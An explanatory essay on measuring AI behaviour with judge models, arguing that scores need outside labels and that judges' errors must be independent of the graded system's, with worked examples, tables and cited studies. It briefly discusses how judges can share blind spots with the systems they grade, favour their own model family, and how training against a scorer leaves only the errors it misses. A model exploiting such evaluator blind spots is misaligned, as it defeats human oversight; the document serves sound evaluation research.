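# Labelling the instruments that measure AI behaviour and keeping them independent of the systems they measure

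## What the instrument is and what independence means

AI evaluation measures what an AI system does, such as how often a chatbot states falsehoods or how readily it helps with a request it should refuse. For a long time, the usual instrument for this was a list of questions with an answer key and a short program that compared replies with the key. Chatbots now write essays, legal memos and working software, which no answer key covers, so the instrument very often includes a second AI model that grades the first one's output.

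How far to trust the reading depends on whether people can check the instrument against labels, meaning recorded right answers, from a source other than the system under test (the model whose behaviour they want to measure) and related models. It also depends on whether the instrument's mistakes are independent of the system's. A thermometer easily meets both conditions, because melting ice supplies a known temperature and nothing that heats the bath makes the mercury misread.

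### One falsehood rate, taken apart

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) gives a template for stating a measurement as the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The question "How often does this chatbot state falsehoods?" becomes something like the share (amount) of false statements (concept) in its replies to a fixed set of questions (instances) that represent the facts professionals look up (population).

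The company Artificial Analysis runs a measurement of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its parts. The items are 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, each with a single exact answer; one of them concerns the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The system replies without web search or other tools, under an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The label is the reference answer, here 24.8. The scorer, the part that gives a verdict on each reply, is another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares the reply with the label and sorts it into one of four classes. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. A formula turns the counts into a rate:

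hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. It measures how often the system states something false when it fails to give the right answer, which differs from the share of all its replies that are false. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies to the remaining 61% of questions, so about 49% of all its replies were false. Either 81% or 49% is a fair answer to how often the chatbot states falsehoods.

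Smaller grading choices also affect the rate. The grading instructions count "100.2 million" as correct where the label is "100 million", but count "28.1 million" as only partially correct where the label is 28, because it adds detail. Only the second reply stays in the denominator. The effect on the rate is surely tiny, but a reader who sees "81%" would not guess that the rule exists. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) makes the general point that a reported score characterises the whole measurement pipeline, not only the model at the end of it.

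The instrument is everything that turns behaviour into a reading: the items, the scorer, the labels and the rules that join them. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5, one of the systems they tested, to write, filter and revise the questions, and they acknowledge that the wording may suit models from the same family. They chose Gemini as the scorer over three other candidates, including GPT-5, because its verdicts came closest to human grading.

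Social scientists have a vocabulary for the choices behind such a number. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level is the background concept, the various things people mean by a word. "Hallucination" might cover invented citations, stale facts, confident guesses and perhaps misleading half-truths. Systematization narrows these meanings to an explicit definition, the systematized concept. For the Artificial Analysis test, this is roughly a reply that contradicts the reference answer when the system could have declined to answer. Operationalization turns the definition into the third level, measurement instruments, by which Wallach and colleagues mean procedures and artefacts such as classifiers, annotation guidelines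 and scoring rules. Applying the instruments to data produces the fourth level, the measurements. Interrogation then works back from the measurements to test their validity, meaning whether they reflect the concept.

Their running example is harder than trivia. To measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups, they suggest counting particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The choice of annotator affects what the labels will contain. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how it feels to be demeaned, and crowdworkers are cheap.

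Wallach and colleagues leave the choice of test data outside the four levels. But when independence matters, the test items should count as part of the instrument, because questions can favour a system just as a grader can. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose scores barely change between runs and pass every internal check. Its items came from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are exactly those that trained on that site. The benchmark therefore measures memory of particular solutions, which no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal.

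Labels test only part of the chain from concept to number. Wallach and colleagues say that validating an instrument on labelled data relies on a single, very narrow definition of validity, and they are right that it is narrow. Even flawless labels cannot reveal that a test ignores chatbots that mislead by saying true things. But the narrow test comes first, because a scorer that cannot separate right replies from wrong ones under the chosen definition is no use for any wider one.

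### People, programs, judge models and probes

Common scorers include people, programs and language models. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, call human graders the current gold standard, though slow, expensive and prone to error. A program can match the reply against the key or run code to see whether it passes its tests. This is fast and repeatable, but it will mark down a right answer if the programmer did not foresee its wording. A judge model is a language model that reads the reply and grades it, usually under a rubric (a written grading scheme) and sometimes with the reference answer.

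The fourth kind, the probe, is a small classifier that takes the system's internal activations (the numbers that pass through its network as it works) and detects a pattern that tends to accompany falsehood. It does not need to read the reply. *Grad Detect* (2026) describes a related method that uses gradients, the directions in which further training would push the system's weights, to detect false answers in eleven open models. A judge model labelled each answer "correct" or "incorrect" by comparing it with a known answer. A scorer that relies on another scorer in this way inherits its errors.

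Until recently, most instruments were programs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. Judge models were used in 17.1%, already more than the 13.0% that used human ratings.

Judge models are attractive mostly because they save time and money. They can handle open-ended text, which programs handle badly, more cheaply than people can. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an influential 2023 result in which strong judge models agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of general chat tasks. Dev and colleagues found that a judge model with one plain rubric equalled or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, while taking over a thousand times less time and money. They compared it with only a few people (three administrative assistants for school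 essays and three research assistants for biology questions), but a gap that large does not need a large sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, expects automated evaluations to be among the first that new outside evaluators run. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), also tells them to validate the automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

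Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, find four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for judge models: that they can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale and that they are cheap. They dispute all four, and argue that people have adopted judge models faster than they have scrutinised them. Cost accounting could settle most of the argument about scale and price, but testing the other two assumptions requires labels.

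Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends in its documentation that developers prefer many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading to fewer questions carefully graded by hand. This is good advice for reducing random error, which averages out over many questions. However, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that sampling more tasks reduces the variance of the result but does not remove systematic distortion by the judge. How much damage this distortion does depends on which answers the judge misgrades.

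### Independent errors

The system errs when it gives a wrong reply. The scorer errs when it gives a wrong verdict, whether by passing a bad reply or by failing a good one. Their errors are independent if, among cases of any given difficulty,

P(both err | difficulty) = P(system errs | difficulty) × P(scorer errs | difficulty)

Independence means that, once you know how hard a case is, learning that the system got it wrong doesn't change how likely it is that the scorer got it wrong too.

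The condition on difficulty matters because, without it, a system and its scorer can look connected when the same questions are just hard for both. Suppose neither ever fails on 500 easy questions, and each independently fails on 40% of 500 hard ones. Each then errs on 200 of the 1,000 questions, and they err together on 500 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 80. Without the condition, the product rule predicts only 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 joint errors.

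Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, defines "difficulty" precisely with a statistical model. The log-odds that an AI model answers an item correctly equal the AI model's ability, minus the item's difficulty, plus an interaction term specific to that AI model and item. The interaction term reflects, for example, that one AI model has memorised a question or that a question happens to be easy for one model family. In these terms, errors are independent when the system's interaction terms are unrelated to the scorer's.

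This property guarantees very little by itself. A scorer that labelled each statement true or false by tossing a coin would have it, because the scorer would be wrong about half the time whatever the system wrote, yet its verdicts would be worthless. Two such scorers would agree only about half the time, and the system's developer could run both, so the property also doesn't guarantee that instruments agree or that someone other than the developer runs them.

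An instrument can also be accurate without being independent. Suppose a developer's in-house judge model gives the right verdict on 980 of 1,000 replies, and all 20 of its errors are false replies that it passes. Lay raters who hold a popular misconception might disagree with it on hundreds of replies. The judge is very accurate, but it errs only on replies where the system has also erred.

Agreement is easier to report than accuracy because it requires two scorers but no answer key. Evaluators often correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa, which Stanford AIMS Lab defines as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. But a scorer can make the same error every time, and two scorers with the same fault can agree on the wrong score. Suppose a developer's two judge models both reward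 length, and its chatbot pads its false answers. The judges will agree on nearly everything, and both will pass the padded answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a real case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

Organisational independence is the evaluator's freedom from the developer's money, staff and control. It guards against conflicts of interest, but an independent evaluator can still use a poor instrument. For example, a charity with no ties to the developer might grade the chatbot with a cheap judge model built from the same base model as the chatbot. That judge could be inaccurate, disagree with every other scorer and repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

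### A thousand questions

Suppose there are 1,000 equally hard questions, each with two possible answers. The system gets 200 wrong, so its true score is 800. The judge model has no answer key. It answers each question itself, also getting 200 wrong, and marks a reply right when it matches its own answer. Because there are only two possible answers, the judge gives the wrong verdict whenever its own answer is wrong, either passing a wrong reply or failing a right one. Its verdicts are therefore 80% accurate, whichever 200 questions it gets wrong.

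If their errors are independent, the system and the judge are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 questions and both right on 640. Their answers match in both groups, so the judge marks 680 answers as right.

Dependence changes the size of the overlap. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) measures it for a pair of judges as the joint rate minus the product of the separate rates, over cases with the same true label. To put this on the familiar scale of a correlation, divide by the spread of each party's errors:

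error correlation = [P(both err) − P(system errs) × P(judge errs)] / √[P(system errs) × P(system right) × P(judge errs) × P(judge right)]

The denominator is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.08 to the joint error rate. That raises the overlap from 40 questions to 120, and the judge reports 840 correct answers.

| Error correlation | Wrong replies passed (of 200) | Right replies failed (of 800) | Reported right (truth: 800) | Kappa between verdicts and truth |
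|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 680 | 0.49 |
| 0.375 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 840 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.375, the judge passes half of the system's errors and fails 100 sound replies. These mistakes cancel, so the total it reports is exactly right. An evaluator who compared only totals would find nothing wrong, but one who used the same judge to keep false statements away from users would let half of them through. To find out whether the instrument is sound, somebody has to check its verdicts case by case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean pairwise error correlation of 0.391 among nine judge models, so 0.375 is a plausible value.

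The cancellation does not last, either. If the system improves until it is wrong on only 100 questions, while the judge's accuracy and the correlation stay the same, the overlap becomes 65 and the judge reports 830 correct answers when the true number is 900. The judge looked perfect before and is now off by seven percentage points, even though it has not changed.

The independent judge gave a worse total than that, 680, but its error is simple to correct. It misjudges a fifth of the good replies and a fifth of the bad ones, so anyone who has learned that rate from labelled cases can solve 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.68 to find the true share of good replies, x = 0.8. Asking more questions would not correct the error, because at 100,000 questions the judge would still report 68%, only with a smaller margin of error.

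A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still rank them wrongly if its errors correlate with those of one system. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* distinguishes a judge with equal accuracy on both systems from one whose accuracy differs between them. Equal accuracy preserves the order when the errors are independent. In the example, the judge marks 620 answers right for a system that is truly right on 700 questions and 680 for one that is right on 800, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. If a third system is right on 750 and its errors correlate with the judge's at 0.5, the judge marks about 823 of its answers right. That is over 140 more than for the system that is right on 800, although the judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both.

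### A copy as judge

The last row of the table shows an exact copy of the system used as the judge. If the copy always answers as the original does, it matches every reply and reports 1,000 right out of 1,000. It would report the same if the system were right on 500, or on none. The verdicts are still 80% accurate, but they carry no information, so kappa is zero. The definition of independence correctly classes the copy as not independent, because the two err together on 20% of questions and the product rule allows only 4%.

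A judge that passes every reply unread would produce the same row of results as a copy of the system being graded. The definition of independence covers only where errors fall, not what causes them, so it cannot distinguish these two judges. Having both grade a second, unrelated system does distinguish them, because the judge that passes everything also passes that system's replies, while the copy fails them wherever the two systems differ.

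A copy of the system can also pass as independent if a question's difficulty is defined as the chance that this same system gets it wrong. The 200 questions it fails then have difficulty 1 and the other 800 have difficulty 0, and the product rule holds within each group because 1 = 1 × 1 and 0 = 0 × 0. The measure of difficulty therefore has to come from outside the pair, from how unrelated models or people do on the same questions. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard, which is surely better than trying them on one. But if all those models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, questions affected by it will look hard, and a judge that shares it will look independent.

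Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ, but this makes the copy only a little more independent. If the system goes wrong nine times in ten on each of 200 questions and one time in forty on each of the other 800, it again makes 200 errors on average. Two separate runs will then both be wrong on more than 160 questions on average, while the system and an unrelated judge of the same accuracy would both be wrong on 40.

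Giving the copy the source document or a reference answer to compare against should help more. Without either, a judge relies on what it learned in training, and a judge related to the model it grades has the same gaps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text whose errors GPT models systematically fail to recognise. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports how much having the source helps judges in general. On one collection of labelled cases, the best judge without the source reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad outputs) of 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the source reached 0.775. These figures measure accuracy rather than independence. A copy with the source could still misread it as the original did, but it would have fewer occasions to repeat the original's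 errors.

Dependence mostly arrives in less pure forms, and it can get in at several points:

- Labels. The system or one of its relatives wrote or checked the answer key, and its mistakes went in with the answers.
- Shared origin. The judge and the system have a base model, a maker, training data or a teacher model in common.
- Shared mistakes. Models with no known ancestor in common still fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.
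- Shared internals. A probe takes its input from the network it is supposed to check, so a change in the system can disturb the probe as well.
- Use over time. Developers train or select systems on a scorer's verdicts, and the errors that survive are the ones it misses.
- Organisation. The developer pays the evaluator, employs its staff or controls what it may see and publish.

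## Why a measurement needs labels from outside

Verdicts from a judge model are easier to get than labels, so an evaluator who suspects one of these dependencies would like to detect it from the verdicts alone. In general this is impossible, because a verdict depends on both the quality of the reply and the scorer's leaning, meaning whatever the scorer rewards or overlooks apart from quality. Different mixtures of the two can produce exactly the same verdicts, so the evaluator needs some fact from elsewhere to tell which mixture is the real one.

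Scorers have biases, as most people accept, and no number of verdicts will reveal those biases. The second claim is less obvious, but there is a short proof of it for one very common kind of judging.

### Quality and leaning

Many evaluations show a judge model two answers and ask which is better. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a quality θ and makes its chance of winning depend on the difference in quality. Because judges tend to favour long or well-formatted answers, it is natural to add a term for that. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the resulting model as

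log-odds that the judge picks a over b = (θa − θb) + c(xa − xb) + κ

Here x records a feature of the answer (such as elaborate wording), c is the strength of the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is its bias towards whichever answer comes first. The evaluator hopes to estimate c by fitting the model to enough comparisons, then subtract that bias and keep the quality.

It will not. Take any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from c. Then

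(θa + δxa) − (θb + δxb) + (c − δ)(xa − xb) = (θa − θb) + c(xa − xb)

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before. Suppose a judge picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The elaborate answer could be better by 1, with the judge having no leaning towards elaborate answers. The two could also be equally good with a leaning of 1, or the elaborate answer could be worse by 1 with a leaning of 2. All three cases give 73%, and adding more answers and comparisons can't tell them apart. An evaluator can, however, detect a leaning towards the first answer by showing the same pair in both orders and comparing the results.

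The feature x can be anything that stays fixed for each answer. Xu and colleagues mention that it could be whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. So a judge that unfairly favours its own family can produce the same comparisons as a fair judge whose family writes better answers.

Xu and colleagues also tested this numerically. They collected verdicts from four judges on sets of 16 to 80 answers, with three random draws at each of four sizes, which made 48 pools. For each pool they moved c up and down, let the qualities readjust, and measured how much worse the model fitted. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places in all 48, although the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Given the proof, any other result would have been very unlikely, and they say it would not surprise a psychometrician. They object that people correct judge models as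 if the comparisons had revealed the leaning.

The mistake is easy to miss because the software still returns a value for c, which it gets by assuming that quality and the feature are unrelated. Where Xu and colleagues made this assumption true by construction, the correction helped five low-cost judges find the best five answers out of 30, raising the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries do tend to be better, so the same kind of correction removed real differences in quality and the share fell from 52% to 43%. The evaluator could not have told from the comparisons alone which case applied.

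One safeguard is to collect trusted verdicts on a few pairs and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted pairs, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials per setting, but the trials came from only 60 pools, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many helpful corrections, applying them only 34% of the time with ten pairs and 59% with forty.

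The other solution is to write the same content twice, once tersely and once with empty elaboration. Both versions have the same quality, θ, so it cancels when the judge compares them, leaving c plus the judge's bias towards the version shown first. With these pairs, moving c by 1 in either direction changed the fit by up to 10.8 nats (units of log-likelihood) in the smallest pools, a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, and by up to 172.7 nats in the largest.

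This second remedy still needs labels. Whoever wrote the elaboration knows that it adds nothing, so the right verdict on that pair is a tie, and a known right verdict is a label. The remedy also works only for leanings that somebody has thought of and can vary while holding quality fixed. Holding quality fixed is much harder when varying a popular misconception than when varying length, because the misconception changes whether the answer is true.

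Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a guarantee with a similar limit. They measure how much a judge's scores shift under changes such as reformatting, then shrink the scores and add random noise so that these changes rarely affect the scores by more than a set amount. They aim for the verdict the judge would have given without the unwanted influence, which they say "is not necessarily correct". A judge that accepts the same false claim in every format needs no adjustment for formatting.

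### Right-or-wrong verdicts

When a judge marks single replies right or wrong instead of comparing pairs, its errors can do worse than shift a score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can exactly reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might mark replies to 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. One system is right on the same 80 and on 5 more. It matches the judge on those 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 95. A better system, right on the 80 and on 15 more, scores 85, because each extra right answer disagrees with the judge and lowers the score.

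Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a general result for yes-or-no verdicts from any number of models asked any number of times. The verdicts are a mixture of two patterns, the one that failures produce and the one that good replies produce:

observed pattern = θ × (pattern for failures) + (1 − θ) × (pattern for good replies)

θ is the share of failures. If the two patterns are identical, every θ from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly. An evaluator who has not ruled out this case therefore learns nothing from the data about how often the system fails.

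It does not help to assume only that the judge gives "fail" verdicts to failures at least as often as to good replies, because the two rates could still be equal, which would make the judge useless. The evaluator has to say how much better than useless the judge is. Chen and colleagues derive their bounds from this information, using error rates measured on outside data.

### Can several scorers check each other?

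A serious objection to this is that statisticians can estimate how often each of several imperfect tests for a disease errs, even when doctors have no perfect test, as is often the case. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to do this for observers when nobody knows the true answers. One of its examples had five anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority opinion, and works out how often each observer departs from it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

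Three scorers that each say "pass" or "fail" can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, so only seven are independent. The unknowns are the share of failures and two error rates for each scorer (how often it misses a failure and how often it flags a good case), which also makes seven. The frequencies therefore give seven equations in seven unknowns, which can generally be solved.

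Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, needed only two tests because they used two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three frequencies, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two disease rates. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method can therefore give good estimates, but confirming these ones required outside labels.

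The trouble is in the count of unknowns. Two error rates per scorer are enough only if the scorers err independently once the true answer is known. Otherwise, the three scorers together need seven numbers to describe their joint behaviour on failures and seven more for good cases, and with the share of failures that makes fifteen. Adding scorers does not close the gap:

| Scorers | Observed frequencies | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns otherwise |
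|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |
| 9 | 511 | 19 | 1,023 |

The method therefore assumes that errors are independent, which is what an evaluator of AI systems wants to test. Hui and Walter considered the assumption reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much less reasonable for two language models trained on much the same text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judge models graded the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on almost none.

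Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, note that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients, which violates the assumption. They then agree more often than independent clinicians would, so the method underestimates their error rates. It can also overestimate the error rate of a reader who doesn't share their errors. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and the method estimated that the second reader missed 36% of the abnormal cases while the others missed about 24%. Walter and Irwig point out that the same data would arise if the first and third readers shared errors, in which case the second reader might have been as good as either of them.

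Four or more scorers give more frequencies than the independence model needs for its estimates, so a statistician can use the extra ones to check whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may have little power, and it can never detect one kind of shared error. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 200 are false, and 80 of the false ones rest on a misconception that three judge models share. Each judge independently flags 90% of the other 120 false replies and 5% of everything else, including the 80. The judges would produce the same verdicts if only 120 replies were false, so the method reports a failure rate of 12% and judges that catch 90% of failures. The true failure rate is 20%, and each judge catches 56% of failures. A hundred judges of the same kind would fit the independence model just as well. The method counts only the false replies that the judges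 can recognise as false.

Another, smaller gap is that a solution fits the data equally well if every "pass" and "fail" is swapped, so we cannot tell from the data whether a panel is mostly right or mostly wrong. Hui and Walter resolve this by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. This is usually safe for judge models, but it may be false on questions where a misconception is widespread.

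Comparing judges is still worthwhile because their disagreements limit how accurate they can be. If two judges give different verdicts on 30% of yes-or-no cases, one of them is wrong each time they differ, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* builds an alarm on this kind of logic, which holds whether or not the judges' errors are correlated. But an alarm of this kind cannot detect mistakes that all the judges share.

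### Correcting the rate

If an evaluator does have labels, the correction is simple arithmetic. Let p be the true share of failures, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and c now the share of good cases that it passes. The judge flags a fraction s of the failures and a fraction 1 − c of the good cases, so the share it flags is f = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c). Solving for p gives

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

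Suppose the judge flags 12% of a chatbot's replies and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. If it catches 90% of failures, the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2%, so the raw 12% is 3.8 points too high. If it catches only 60%, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 12.7%, and the raw figure is 0.7 points too low. The evaluator can't tell which rate is right without knowing what share of failures the judge catches.

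When failures are rare, c matters even more. If the judge passes 90% of the good replies instead of 95%, and s is 0.9, the same 12% flag rate implies a failure rate of only 2.5%. c is easier to measure than s, because a random sample contains plenty of good replies. Suppose c is 0.95, s is about 0.6, and experts label 500 replies at random. Only about 64 of them will be failures, so the estimate of s has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the failure rate could be from about 10% to 16%. An evaluator who sends experts only the flagged replies can't estimate s, because the failures the judge missed are among the replies it didn't flag.

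Sometimes the labels can establish only a minimum accuracy for the judge. If it catches at least 60% of failures and passes at least 95% of good replies, Chen and colleagues' bounds put the failure rate between 7.4% and 20%. This range is wide, but it holds no matter what the judge's errors are related to.

These error rates have to be measured on the system being evaluated. Reusing a value of s from an older chatbot would save labelling, but it can distort the result. Suppose the judge caught 90% of the older chatbot's mistakes, which were blatant, but catches only 60% of the new one's, which are subtle. If the judge flags 12% of the new chatbot's replies and the evaluator plugs in 0.9, the report gives a failure rate of 8.2% when the true rate is 12.7%. If the older chatbot fails on 10% of its replies, the correction gets that figure right, so the new chatbot looks better than the older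 one when it is actually worse. Extra labels on the older chatbot wouldn't reveal the error, because they would only confirm that s was 0.9 there.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out the size of this mistake. In the notation used here, where s₀ and c₀ are the borrowed rates and s and c the true ones,

error in p = [p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(c₀ − c)] / (s₀ + c₀ − 1)

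The paper's analysis assumes that the judge cannot tell which system it is grading, which rules out favouritism. The error arises because different systems produce different kinds of work, and the judge grades some kinds less accurately. The paper cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing runs by AI agents with expert labels. Three judges recognised between 84% and 88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Such judges would make an agent that takes more steps look worse than it is.

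In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's score using the same pair of error rates, which they knew exactly. The corrected scores never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts, and the least accurate score was off by almost 25 percentage points. When experts instead labelled a random sample of each agent's own runs, the largest bias was under 0.3 points.

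A compromise is to measure s separately for each type of case and assume that it stays the same within a type. This requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 types by length, kind of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. With 600 labels, only about 21% of an agent's work fell into types with enough of both, and even 4,800 labels raised this to about 80%.

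### A small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one

There is also a way to use labels that does not require s and c separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For a failure rate, the calculation is

estimate = share flagged in the large unlabelled set + (share of failures in the labelled set − share flagged in the labelled set)

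The bracket measures how far the judge's total is off, and adding it removes the bias. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 replies and flags 12%. Experts label another 500 randomly chosen replies and find 70 failures, or 14%. The judge flags 66 of those 500. It misses 28 of the failures and wrongly flags 24 good replies, so its total is too low by 4 in 500, or 0.8 points. The estimate is 12% + 0.8% = 12.8%. This is lower than the experts' 14% because the large set shows that the 500 replies happened to include more flagged cases than usual (13.2% compared with 12%).

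This works for any judge, however bad, as long as the labelled and unlabelled replies are random draws from the same source. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the difference estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the same system produce both sets of replies. It estimates p, s and the false-alarm rate together and keeps the judge's error rates within a range that the labelled cases support. When labels are few, this method can be more precise than prediction-powered inference, but it may be somewhat biased if the range is wrong.

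The judge's 10,000 verdicts improve precision only modestly, even though the judge agrees with the experts on about 90% of replies. With 500 labels and no judge, the 95% margin of error in the example is about 3.0 points. Adding the verdicts in the simple way reduces it to 2.9. Weighting them optimally reduces it to about 2.5, which a little over 700 labels would achieve alone.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen cases, a judge can multiply the value of each label by at most 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. They then show that r² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds at its task. Such a judge can at best double the value of each label, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many labels as without a judge, even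 with unlimited verdicts.

If the system fails on 10% of replies and the judge misgrades 10%, finding out how often the judge is wrong is about as hard as finding out how often the system is. In the best case, the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags an equal number of good replies, which saves 44% of the labels. At the other extreme, a judge that marks one reply in ten as a failure at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and report the right total. It would still save no labels, because the evaluator could not know the total was right without them.

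Their experiments used a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, with models from 2023 and 2024. The saving stayed below half except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The models are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models were tested.

The limit applies only when the judge is no better at judging than the system is at the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only a fraction ε of the system's number of mistakes, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. A judge with a tenth as many errors could in principle make each label worth up to twenty. A judge may well make far fewer errors than the system when checking is much easier than doing, for instance when the judge has a source document that the system lacked. This is much less likely for a new model that outperforms every available judge. Choosing more carefully which cases to label is another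 possible way around the limit, but in one simulation by Ameur and colleagues the ideal choice reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with choosing at random.

### Is it circular for models to judge models?

Some critics would say that this effort is misplaced because a model's verdict on another model can never count as evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue this in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. Suppose an AI agent consults a "risk expert" that is really another language model, and the software records its reply, "High risk", as an observation. The reply is only another model's claim, but the software treats it as a fact because it arrived through a trusted channel. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering and argue that it applies equally to judge models. They think a stronger or better-calibrated judge would not help, because its output is still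 a claim.

They are right when the second model is uncalibrated. Its approval of the first model is weak evidence if the two were trained on the same text, and the example of three judges with a shared misconception shows how confident a wrong answer can look.

However, Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion about calibration does not follow from their own definitions, which allow a step in reasoning to add justification if it introduces new observations. A label can be a new observation, for instance when someone looks up the heating value of coal coke or runs code to see whether it works. Once an evaluator has used 500 such labels to find that a judge catches 60% of this system's failures and passes 95% of its good replies, "the judge flagged 12%" supports a conclusion about the failure rate, just as the height of a mercury column supports one about temperature, even though the judge is a language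 model. Romanchuk and Bondar also limit their theorem to software that treats what a tool observes and what a model generates as the same kind of thing, so it does not apply to an evaluator who keeps labels and verdicts in separate columns.

Their objection still applies to labels that are themselves a model's claims. Xu and colleagues allow a stronger judge to supply the trusted verdicts, which is cheap, but then the stronger judge needs checking too. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the judges' biases, the correction is "silently wrong". It proposes a way to estimate how contaminated the reference set is, but every real panel of judges in its tests failed the preliminary check the method requires.

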